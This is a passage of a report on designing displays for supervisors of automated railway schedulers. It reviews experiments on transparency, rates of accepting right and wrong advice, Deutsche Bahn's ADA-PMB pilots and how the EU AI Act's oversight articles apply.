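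| Layer | What it contains for E and L |
|---|---|
| Always visible | The trains, the scheduler's mode and area, the time of the newest data, overrides in force |
| On an alert | E first and L waiting, both 7 minutes late, "L first is better if E loses more than 1 minute", decide by 10:05 |
| On request | The full comparison, the scheduler's objective, past forecast errors, earlier plans |

The always-visible layer has to include any information that operators would not notice was missing, such as the age of the data. Alerts also take up operators' attention, so the software should group them by cause before showing them.

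Which layer a fact belongs in should depend on the case. If E were only 2 minutes late, keeping the order would add 4 train-minutes of delay and changing it would add 16, so the break-even point could stay in the bottom layer. At 7 minutes late, the break-even point belongs in the alert. A workable rule is to move a fact up a layer when a plausible change in it would reverse the decision. Showing such facts only on request is risky, because people in the experiment on evaluative AI who had to ask for evidence made limited use of it.

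The right amount of detail also changes with the phase of the work. Li and colleagues recommend showing reasons and forecasts during planning or high uncertainty, and brief cues about the current state during execution, when too much information can impair performance. They add that people doing familiar tasks can often infer what a machine is about to do from little information. At 09:51, the supervisor has 14 minutes, enough time to use the comparison. At 10:04, the alert should show only the choice, the deadline and the result of doing nothing. Li and colleagues' advice comes from earlier research and from applying the scheme to three scenarios, so it is a reasonable starting point for a design but has not been tested.

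Mussi and colleagues propose combining ecological interface design with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines share activities over time. The ecological analysis determines what to show and how. The framework places each activity, such as noticing, deciding or acting, on a timeline and shows how abstract a view of the system it requires. They also cite a scale of detail from an executive overview at level 1 to detailed logs at level 6. They note that no general "cookbook" for such designs exists yet.

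### How much detail is worth its cost?

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, offer a way to calculate how much detail an explanation should keep. The *information bottleneck* is a method for simplifying data while preserving whatever helps to predict something of interest. It measures information in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The method looks for the simplification that does best on this formula:

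maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* × *I*(*X*; *Z*)

*X* is the full detail, *Z* is the simplified version on the screen, and *Y* is what the person needs to predict. The first term is how much *Z* reveals about *Y*. The second is the complexity of *Z*, meaning how much of the detail in *X* it keeps. The number *β* sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher *β* leads to a coarser display.

Suppose E could be 1 to 16 minutes late, with each whole minute equally likely. The supervisor only needs to know which order causes less delay, and keeps the planned order if the delays are equal.

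| The display shows | Complexity | Information about the better order | Result with *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact minute | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| "Up to 8" or "more than 8" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| "Odd" or "even" | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The two-way split at 8 minutes is best because it leaves out only detail that doesn't affect the choice. The odd-or-even display is just as simple but useless. If *β* were above 1, showing nothing would be best, since the penalty for even the best split would exceed its benefit.

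The result depends heavily on what the designer chooses as *Y*. If the supervisor also wants to know how many train-minutes are at stake, each of the 16 values gives a different answer. The exact minute then provides 4 bits about *Y* and scores 3.6, while the two-way split still scores 0.9. Designers can use the formula to find how to simplify, but someone who knows the job has to decide what supervisors need to predict.

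Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the two terms correspond to what people experience. In one online experiment, participants saw a grid of 25 squares with hidden rewards. A heat map grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would collect the most reward, and rated their workload. Some groupings followed the true rewards, while others ignored them, for example by dividing the grid into vertical strips, which made them as unhelpful as "odd" or "even". A second experiment used colours instead of positions. Each analysis included 45 people.

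The researchers replaced the first term with *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting the reward from the heat map, because a count of bits doesn't distinguish a small error from a large one. In the grid experiment, people understood the rewards less well as distortion rose, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. The link between complexity and workload was weaker. It was clear for one reward pattern (0.53) but not the other (0.23), and neither colour pattern showed a significant correlation by itself. When the researchers pooled the patterns and allowed for differences between individuals, workload rose with complexity in both experiments.

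If the relationship holds in a control room, a designer could set the highest acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and minimise distortion. This is not yet practical. The participants had no time limit and no other work, unlike a dispatcher, who has deadlines and phone calls to answer. The method also requires the true reward function. A solver's objective would provide one, but a learned policy might not follow the reward it was trained on. The exact calculation becomes slow as the number of possible situations grows.

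In the colour experiment, lower distortion did not reliably help people draw better paths. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this mainly to lucky guesses, but they also point out that the heat map was separate from the grid where participants drew the path, so people had to translate from one to the other. In the first experiment, the heat map was on the grid itself.

### Deutsche Bahn's second window

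Dispatchers who use ADA-PMB, Deutsche Bahn's assistant, have to make a similar translation. The recommendation is in one window and the trains are in another, so dispatchers match them by train number. A separate window is useful in a pilot project because developers can probably change it without touching the control system that the railway depends on. But the recommendation can stop matching the trains in the other window, because they keep moving after it appears.

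Zieger and Richta give an example of the integrated display meant to replace this arrangement. Train 1234 is on time at station X, and the faster train 567 is 3 minutes late. When the dispatcher selects the warning symbol at the station, the display shows a proposal for 567 to overtake 1234. The dispatcher, and then the signal setter, can accept or reject it with a button, and they need to talk only if they disagree.

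This is layered disclosure with very little in the alert. If five symbols appeared at once, a dispatcher would have to open each one to find out which decision was due first. The window already shows the time left, so the simplest improvement would be to put that time next to the symbol.

On Chen's levels, the display shows the intended action (level 1), and Zieger and Richta plan to add the effects of the change (level 3). They describe nothing that gives the reason for the change (level 2), so the dispatcher of an on-time train would not learn why it should wait for a late one. The system has the information to explain this. Deutsche Bahn chose mathematical optimisation over machine learning partly because a learned model's solutions are hard to explain, and because the company must not discriminate between train operators. The layer shown on request could therefore give the delay under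 both train orders and the proven gap between the proposed plan and the best possible one.

Integration also makes it easier to accept a proposal without reading it. A dispatcher who has to telephone a signal setter must put the proposal into words, and the signal setter may object on the basis of local knowledge. If each only had to press a button, each could assume the other had checked the proposal. Showing the consequence for each train beside the "accept" button would reduce that risk and take little extra time.

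In September 2025, the integrated display was still a goal. Slides by Richta (2025) show the target as recommendations with accept and reject functions in LeiDis-D, Deutsche Bahn's dispatching system. The pilots, however, had expanded. The first began on Berlin's suburban railway in 2020, and the first on a line with mixed traffic followed between Frankfurt and Hanau in 2022. On the line from Munich to Lindau, where a pilot started in March 2025, signal setters use the tool directly on stretches that no dispatcher monitors. ADA-PMB can also recommend moving the place where two trains pass each other on a single-track line, which is close to the case of E and L.

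Trackopedia's undated news item *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the company has since rolled out the tool in four regions with dense traffic, including the lines from Munich to Lindau and from Stuttgart to Plochingen. The tool remains advisory and generates recommendations every minute, so a proposal could change while a dispatcher is reading it. The display should keep an opened proposal in place and mark it as outdated if a newer run produces a different one.

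Richta also reports that staff around Frankfurt followed about 70% of the tool's recommendations on the order in which trains should merge (7,183 followed, 3,048 not). When trains ran as recommended, their timekeeping improved by an estimated 100 seconds on average, though the effect varied widely between locations. These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the second window. A dispatcher who would have chosen the same order anyway may count as having followed the advice, and an average over all hours doesn't show what happened in the busy periods when, according to Zieger and Richta, recommendations go unused. Deutsche Bahn could record which recommendations dispatchers open and how much time they have left when they do.

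## What experiments show about transparency and performance

Staff around Frankfurt followed about 70% of ADA-PMB's recommendations, but that figure doesn't show whether they followed the right ones. Rejecting the rest improved on the software only if most of those recommendations were bad. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is right, so they can measure how well people choose what to follow and test whether a more informative display makes a difference.

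### Why trust ratings are not enough

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an experiment in which it would have been a mistake to treat participants' higher ratings of trust in the software as an improvement, as many studies do. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested route changes. The display showed the suggestion alone, the suggestion with a reason such as fog, or the suggestion, the reason and the age of the fog report.

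Participants accepted the fewest wrong suggestions when they saw the reason without the report's age. Their trust ratings were also lowest with that display, though the differences were small. A designer who chose a display by its trust ratings would have picked the one with the report's age, which led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

People also rely on software for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) mentions the risk of the decision and people's ability to do the task themselves. A dispatcher with four other conflicts to resolve may accept a plan despite doubting it.

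A better measure is whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting right advice is a *correct acceptance*, and rejecting it is *disuse*. Rejecting wrong advice is a *correct rejection*, and accepting it is *misuse*. Suppose a scheduler makes 200 recommendations about which of two trains should go first, and 180 of them (90%) are right. A supervisor accepts 95% of the right advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice.

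| | Advice right (180) | Advice wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepts | 171 correct acceptances | 14 cases of misuse |
| Supervisor rejects | 9 cases of disuse | 6 correct rejections |

With only two possible orders, every wrong acceptance or rejection gives a wrong result. The supervisor is therefore right in 177 cases of 200, or 88.5%, which is worse than the scheduler alone. In general:

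accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *h* the share of right advice that the supervisor accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice that he or she rejects. The supervisor matches the scheduler when

*r* = *p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *p*)

If 90% of the advice is right (*p* = 0.90) and the supervisor accepts 95% of that right advice (*h* = 0.95), the supervisor must reject 45% of the wrong advice to be correct as often as if they had accepted all the advice. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so each percentage point of disuse (rejecting right advice) cancels the gain from nine percentage points of correct rejection.

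Improving on a scheduler's decisions gets harder as schedulers improve. If the advice is right 99% of the time, a supervisor who catches every error but rejects 2% of the right advice does worse than the scheduler alone.

Errors are seldom equally harmful, but counting them gives each the same weight. Wrongly keeping the order adds 2 train-minutes of delay if express E is 9 minutes late, but 16 if it is 16 minutes late. In the table, the supervisor prevents 6 wrong acceptances and adds 9 wrong rejections, so supervision is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

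### Two reviews

Bhaskara found five studies that compared different amounts of transparency. In most of them, software advised participants as they directed simulated vehicles or troops. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which participants chose between the software's plan for a group of unmanned vehicles and an alternative. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

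| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | People improve on the software if it is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 70% of the time |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 84% of the time |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 88% of the time |

Showing the reasons for advice helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Showing uncertainty, such as a note that nobody knew how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, mainly helped them reject wrong advice. Even with the best display, people who accepted and rejected advice at these rates would slightly lower the accuracy of a scheduler that is right 90% of the time. This comparison is rough, because people would probably accept more advice from a scheduler they knew to be that reliable.

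In other experiments, extra information brought no further benefit or made results worse. In the convoy study, adding the report's age cancelled the improvement from showing the reason. In a route-planning study, people used more fuel, but not more battery power, when they saw predictions as well as reasons.

Only one of the five studies, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness. They paused a simulation and asked participants about a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Participants best understood and anticipated the robot's behaviour when they saw its reasons and predicted outcomes. Adding uncertainty information to the display brought no further gain, and Bhaskara suggests that too much information overwhelms people. However, scores with and without this information did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence of overload.

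The convoy result matters for railway displays because they should also show how old their data are. The participants learned that the report was an hour old, but not what that meant for the fog. A dispatcher who sees only a report's age could be confused in the same way, which is another reason to show what an overdue report means for E's arrival.

A later review is more favourable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched systematically for controlled experiments in safety-critical work and found 17. Their review is also the first article in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Experiments in this field cover areas such as air traffic control, robotics, support for ground troops, search and rescue, and process control.

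Overall, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without increasing mental workload when people responded to proposals or supervised software that acted on its own. The review did not draw the same conclusion about people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of software and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

Both reviews found that extra information usually leaves workload unchanged. Bhaskara is more doubtful about the highest levels of detail, but had only five studies to draw on, one of which did not report its statistics in full. A designer can reasonably conclude from both reviews that reasons are worth showing, but neither establishes how much more information to add.

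### Better reasons, more agreement

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people would use advice more accurately if they saw the software's reasoning, its confidence, or both. They recruited 131 undergraduates for two-hour sessions with 200 simulated missions. In each mission, participants had 25 seconds to choose one of two unmanned vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. It also depended on the weight given to each factor and on conditions such as rain along the route. The software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

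Each participant did half the missions with a simple display that showed which criteria mattered most. In the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the software rated higher on each criterion, with charts of how it had adjusted each score for the conditions. An attentive participant could use these charts to catch errors, because the rain symbol was missing if the software had failed to account for rain, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the rain's effect.

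With the detailed display, participants accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the evidence of an error was on the screen.

To separate better judgement from greater willingness to agree, the researchers used signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(1 − *r*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(1 − *r*)]

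The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that a person distinguishes right advice from wrong advice better, and a lower *c* means that they agree more readily with both. The detailed display raised *d*′ but also lowered *c*.

The difference matters because a supervisor can become more accurate just by agreeing more often. The supervisor in the first table, who accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, has a *d*′ of about 1.1. A supervisor who accepts 98% and 82% has almost the same *d*′, so is no better at telling good plans from bad. Yet when 90% of the advice is right, the second supervisor's accuracy is 90%, compared with 88.5% for the first. A control room that measured only overall accuracy would record an improvement, even though its supervisors were catching fewer errors.

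Half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). When confidence was lower, they took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. When it was higher, they did the opposite. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the group that saw confidence labels did no better overall than the group that did not.

The label had little chance of helping by itself. Someone who cannot check the advice should accept it even when it is right only 60% of the time, since the alternative is right only 40% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots handling aircraft icing, in which the software was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence trials. Pilots could do well by rejecting low-confidence advice, and those who saw the confidence level were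 less likely to follow wrong advice.

A label reading "somewhat confident" on the plan for E and L should therefore prompt the supervisor to check the plan rather than reverse the order. That makes the label most useful next to something the supervisor can check, such as the time of E's next report.

### Seeing the situation as well as the advice

The charts in that experiment showed how the software had reached its advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, instead gave people information about the situation the software was judging. Participants, recruited online, played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. They looked at six charts of a proposed trajectory and chose to execute or abort the landing, then saw the software's recommendation and made a final decision.

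Some participants also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Others saw the same information and had to answer a question about each item. A control group saw none of it. Each person decided on ten landings. In the first phase, with 90 participants, the software was always right. In the second, with another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather.

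When the software was always right, the extra information helped people reach the right decision by themselves. Their first choices matched the software's in about 80–95% of cases, compared with 60–85% in the control group. All groups' final choices were about equally good, because the control group could follow the software.

Following the software's recommendations was less helpful in the second phase. When the software was wrong, people who had information about the situation agreed with it significantly less often than the control group did. Their agreement fell towards 40%, so they still accepted many bad recommendations. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so measuring trust alone would not have shown the improvement.

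Srivastava and colleagues describe their method as showing the situation before the recommendation. The experiment does not isolate the effect of that order, because the control group never saw the situation and every group made a first choice before seeing the advice. Some of the information was also about the weather, which caused the software's failures. A dispatcher would benefit in the same way from a display of closed tracks if the scheduler usually failed because it did not account for closures, but perhaps not if it usually failed because its running times were wrong.

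### Navigators, nuclear operators and pilots

Students and online volunteers have no experience of the work they simulate, but several studies have tested professionals. In one, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ships' navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). The dissertation reports effects of transparency on situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but none on mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to be careful with transparency when decisions are urgent.

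In nuclear control rooms, the benefit of transparency depended on what the automation did. In a series of experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped with component-level automation, which controls individual parts of a plant. The benefits did not appear again in the third experiment, where the automation took over the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about applying the principle to software that acts more like an agent.

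A railway scheduler could be either type of automation. Software that requests a route for one train resembles component-level automation, and a signaller can compare the request with the track diagram. Software that carries out a twenty-minute plan for a whole area is closer to automation that executes a procedure. The supervisor has to keep track of a sequence of actions, and knowing the state of each signal may not be enough for that.

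A related report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), adds that after a failure, regulators and the companies that operate the plants must be able to trace what the automation did. A display built for quick decisions will not make this possible by itself, so the scheduler also needs to keep a record of what it did.

A recent military study appears to contradict the other studies. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, November 2025). In ten-minute sessions, each aviator monitored warning lights, responded to radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks. Software estimated the aviator's workload and, when it was too high, either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking. In half the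 sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a takeover.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made it harder for aviators to understand the situation and anticipate events, but their published averages support only part of this conclusion. They recommend hiding such information by default.

| Average result | Panel, software decides | Panel, aviator decides | No panel, software decides | No panel, aviator decides |
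|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Anticipation (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 62.2 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 61.8 |

Understanding was indeed lower with the panel, but anticipation was much higher and the workload ratings hardly differed. Pilots also handled several tasks at once better with the panel, according to the scoring rule given with the averages. Either that rule or the written conclusion must be wrong, and the study is poor evidence against transparency until someone establishes which.

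Who decides whether to use automation has a more consistent effect. Aviators understood the situation better when they chose whether the software took over. Part of this improvement may come from the test, since one question was about which tasks the software had been doing, and a person who had switched the automation on would naturally remember that.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once right and wrong advice are considered separately.

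| Task | What the display added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for unmanned vehicles | Reasons | More | More |
| Planning for unmanned vehicles | Uncertainty about conditions | About the same | More |
| Guiding a convoy | The reason for a new route | About the same | More |
| Guiding a convoy | The age of the report | About the same | Fewer |
| Choosing a vehicle | The software's calculations | More | About the same |
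| Landing a probe | The conditions at the landing site | Slightly more | More |

A possible explanation is that people reject more wrong advice when they can easily see a reason to doubt it, such as a dust storm near the landing site or uncertainty about fog. The charts of the software's calculations also contained evidence of errors, but to find it, participants had to notice a missing symbol or compare numbers in different parts of the screen within 25 seconds. Most of the chart appeared to support the recommendation. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

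If this is correct, a display should state contradictions directly, so that the supervisor doesn't have to find them by comparing two views. In the earlier case of the unlocked points, it could read "scheduler has these points as locked, interlocking reports them free".

The effect of transparency also depends on how reliable the software is. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants how reliable the software was before each block of trials. A more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice only when the software was less reliable, perhaps because they saw little reason to examine the display when it was more reliable. Transparency may therefore help least with highly reliable schedulers, which railways are most likely to buy.

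Results differ even between similar tasks. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on unmanned vehicles, greater transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling it from correct advice. Designers should therefore include deliberately wrong advice when they test a new display, because a test with only correct advice cannot show whether operators accept wrong advice.

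### Automatic Route Setting in Britain

British signallers have worked with automation for decades. Automatic Route Setting uses the timetable and the positions of trains to request routes, and it decides the order of trains at junctions. It acts without waiting for approval, but the signaller can intervene.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied automated route setting for rail signallers in a simulator and in service. In the simulator, signallers worked with no automation, with simple automation that sent trains along fixed paths, and with automation that set routes from the timetable. Their perceived workload fell as the level of automation increased, in both normal traffic and disruptions. Performance differed least between signallers when they used the highest level of automation. The simple automation provided much of the benefit.

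For the field study, the researchers observed experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each, recorded their actions, and compared these with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. Signallers behaved very differently from one another even when their workstations and traffic were similar. Some intervened often, while others left the system to work and spent more time on other things.

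Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among these signallers the strongest factor was understanding the automation. This is plausible for people who have used the same system for years. They already know roughly how often it makes a poor decision, but they need to recognise when it is about to make one. An explanation that helps a signaller learn how the system tends to behave could therefore be useful long after the decision it explains.

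The study could not show that understanding causes trust, because signallers who trust the system may take more interest in how it works. It also did not determine which interventions were right. A signaller who intervenes often may be correcting real errors or rejecting good decisions, and an observer cannot tell which. Still, of these studies, it is the closest to a railway supervisor's work. The variation between signallers suggests that an average result will describe few of them well.

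### Advice in the controller's own style

People may also reject advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn use the term *strategic conformance* for the match between the software's way of solving a problem and the operator's way. They tested its effect in a simulation with 16 professional air traffic controllers. Each controller first resolved a set of conflicts between aircraft and later received what looked like advice from software. Some of it was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution to the same conflict.

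Controllers accepted the advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own style, but they still rejected some of their own solutions. They would therefore reject some advice even from software that copied them perfectly, either because people don't always solve the same problem the same way or because they distrust a solution that seems to come from a machine.

All the advice would have resolved the conflict, so a higher acceptance rate didn't mean safer traffic. In practice, matching could preserve bad habits. A scheduler that had learned the Swedish habit of favouring on-time trains would let L go first even when E is only 7 minutes late, and dispatchers would probably accept the recommendation readily.

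Westin and colleagues think the method is most useful when a control room introduces new software. Scheduling software could follow the local style when two plans are about equally good, and show the difference in delay when they are not. If it always followed the local style, its plans would match the supervisor's even when a second opinion would help.

### From students to dispatchers

A result from a two-hour session with students may not hold for someone with fifteen years in a control room, because students lack the knowledge and habits that come with experience. These can make a dispatcher's reliance on automated scheduling better or worse. A dispatcher may reject a bad plan because they know that the line is slippery in autumn, or reject a good one because it breaks a habit.

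Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that novices differ from experts in skill and motivation, and that their task lacked the complexity and competing demands of real operations. They also note that studies with experts in more realistic settings have generally found that transparency improves performance. The direction of the main result therefore seems to carry over fairly well, though there is less reason to expect an effect of the same size. In the nuclear experiments, transparency did not help with every kind of automation.

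Replying to a fellow researcher's criticism, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance during twenty years of realistic simulator studies. Their experience is a reason to test a scheduler's display in the control room where people will use it, or in a close copy.

Active operators are scarce, though, and have limited time for experiments. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, ran three large experiments to work out how to use novices in research on common control-room tasks. Its method also includes formerly licensed operators and others who know the industry. A railway could likewise test early designs with novices and later ones with retired dispatchers, and save the final tests for current dispatchers.

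Errors are also far more common in experiments than in service. Participants who chose vehicles received 50 wrong recommendations in about two hours, and they learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. A dispatcher who handles 12 conflicts an hour makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If the scheduler is right 99% of the time, about one recommendation per shift is wrong, and the dispatcher may never learn which. Dispatchers therefore have less reason to stay alert than the participants did, and less chance to learn what a bad recommendation looks like.

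Short sessions can't show whether supervisors lose skill. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does as conditions change. On average, such automation improved performance moderately and reduced workload compared with fixed automation or manual control. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two tested participants on manual work afterwards, with mixed results. Johnson also recommends showing what the automation is doing and why, but gives no separate estimate of how much this helps.

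Railways can fill some of these gaps with their own records, but they need a lot of them. Suppose a supervisor rejects 30% of wrong advice and the railway wants to measure this rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

*n* = 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 81 wrong recommendations

If the scheduler is right 90% of the time, the railway would need about 810 recommendations, or 8 to 9 shifts, to collect 81 wrong ones. At 99%, it would need about 8,100, or 84 shifts. Deutsche Bahn has counted more than 10,000 recommendations around Frankfurt, which would probably be enough for the staff as a group if someone worked out which ones were right.

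That takes some care, because a good recommendation can turn out badly. In the earlier example with five equally likely delays for E, keeping the order was the better choice but would turn out worse one time in five. Anyone who judged the scheduler by the outcome would count that case as wrong advice, and would credit a supervisor who rejected the advice for no good reason. A fairer method is to simulate both orders using only the information available at 09:51, and to record separately anything the supervisor knew that was missing from the scheduler's data.

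## What standards and laws require

Few laws would stop a railway from showing the supervisor only "Train E +7. Conflict resolved." The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to forbidding such a display. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and Article 13 on transparency and Article 14 on human oversight cover what people can see and do. Most railway schedulers will probably fall outside both articles, but they are a useful checklist for a display even where they don't apply.

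### From legal duty to display

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. Here they would be the software supplier and the railway. The European Commission's *Article 13* (online text as amended in July 2026) requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, how the provider measured that accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

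All of those instructions can go in a manual, but an operator making a decision at 09:51 will not open it to check whether the scheduler takes driver hours into account. A designer who wants to fulfil the purpose of Article 13 would show the limits that matter for the current decision on the screen. The article also requires less explanation than its title suggests. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a scheduler that cannot explain why local train L is waiting does not obviously break the rule.

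The European Commission's *Article 14* is more concrete and requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the person must be able to do | What the display could contain for E and L | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The scheduler's mode and area, the age of its data, what its model omits, its recent forecast errors | How much understanding is enough |
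| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (*automation bias*) | The fact most likely to reverse the decision, next to the "accept" button | What counts as awareness, and how anyone would check it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Which plan "+7" refers to, what the scheduler minimises, what a confidence figure covers | Whether each decision needs its own explanation |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation | The other order and its effects, with "decide by 10:05" | How much time the person must have |
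| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control, with a list of the decisions people would then have to make | What a safe state is while trains are moving |

The lack of a minimum time for overriding a decision matters most for a scheduler. A supervisor who first sees the conflict at 10:04 and can reject the plan only until 10:05 has hardly any time to decide. A regulator might still object to this, because Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the provider has no specific minimum to design for.

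The idea of a "safe state" suits a factory robot better than a scheduler. A robot can stand still, but E and L keep moving towards the same section if the scheduler stops, and a power grid cannot stop without a blackout. For a scheduler, a safe state probably means the interlocking keeps working and a named person takes over the pending decisions. Narrower overrides, such as rejecting one decision, will usually be more useful than the stop button.

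Awareness of automation bias is even harder to turn into a requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard this duty is to enforce in law, and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a supervisor accepts plans unread because the railway has understaffed the desk, the supplier can do little about it. A provider that tries to comply by printing "do not over-rely on this system" at the top of the screen is unlikely to achieve much, because people in the experiment with unmanned vehicles accepted wrong advice even when the evidence of the error was in front of them.

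### Which schedulers are covered?

A system can be high-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, or because of the product it belongs to. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list railways or air traffic, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "road traffic" as traffic on surface roads.

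Electricity is on the list, but a grid scheduler is high-risk only if it is a safety component, which under the draft means that it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not count. The operator's government must also have designated it as a critical entity under a separate directive. An assistant such as GridOptions would probably not be high-risk by these tests. The European Commission's examples of software outside the entry include assistants that make recommendations based on predicted energy consumption.

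The draft's other electricity examples are hard to reconcile. It treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the purpose is to support decisions about load distribution or stability, but not if the purpose is to let a human operator check the anomalies. Software that warns the control centre of an impending outage is also not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and only adds to the operator's options.

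Under that reasoning, the presence of a human supervisor helps take the software out of the high-risk category, and the duty to give that supervisor the means to supervise then no longer applies. This is defensible if operators judge each warning or recommendation, but less so if they accept them all unread.

The product route depends on Annex I, which lists European product-safety laws, including those for railways and civil aviation. An AI system becomes high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI on a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

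The scheduler for E and L does not do this. If it chooses badly, trains run late, but the interlocking still keeps them apart. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes this clearer. Its preamble does not treat a system as having a "safety function" if it is intended solely to assist users, optimise performance, improve service efficiency or automate.

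The Commission's draft guidelines also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever it was designed for. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient counts if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. By that test, a railway scheduler is not a safety component only as long as a separate system prevents collisions. The draft dates from May and uses the definition from before the amendment, so the final guidelines may differ.

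Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly even to a railway safety component. Railway and aviation products belong to Section B of Annex I, and the European Commission lists only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 as applying to them. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the sectors' own laws are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires new implementing rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

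The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates, which replace the general date of 2 August 2026.

| System | Probable treatment | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
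|---|---|---|
| Railway scheduler with an independent interlocking | Not a safety component | They do not |
| Grid assistant that only recommends actions | Outside Annex III, under the draft guidelines | They do not |
| AI that directly protects a critical operator's grid | High-risk under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product in Annex I, Section A, such as a lift | High-risk if the product needs independent assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
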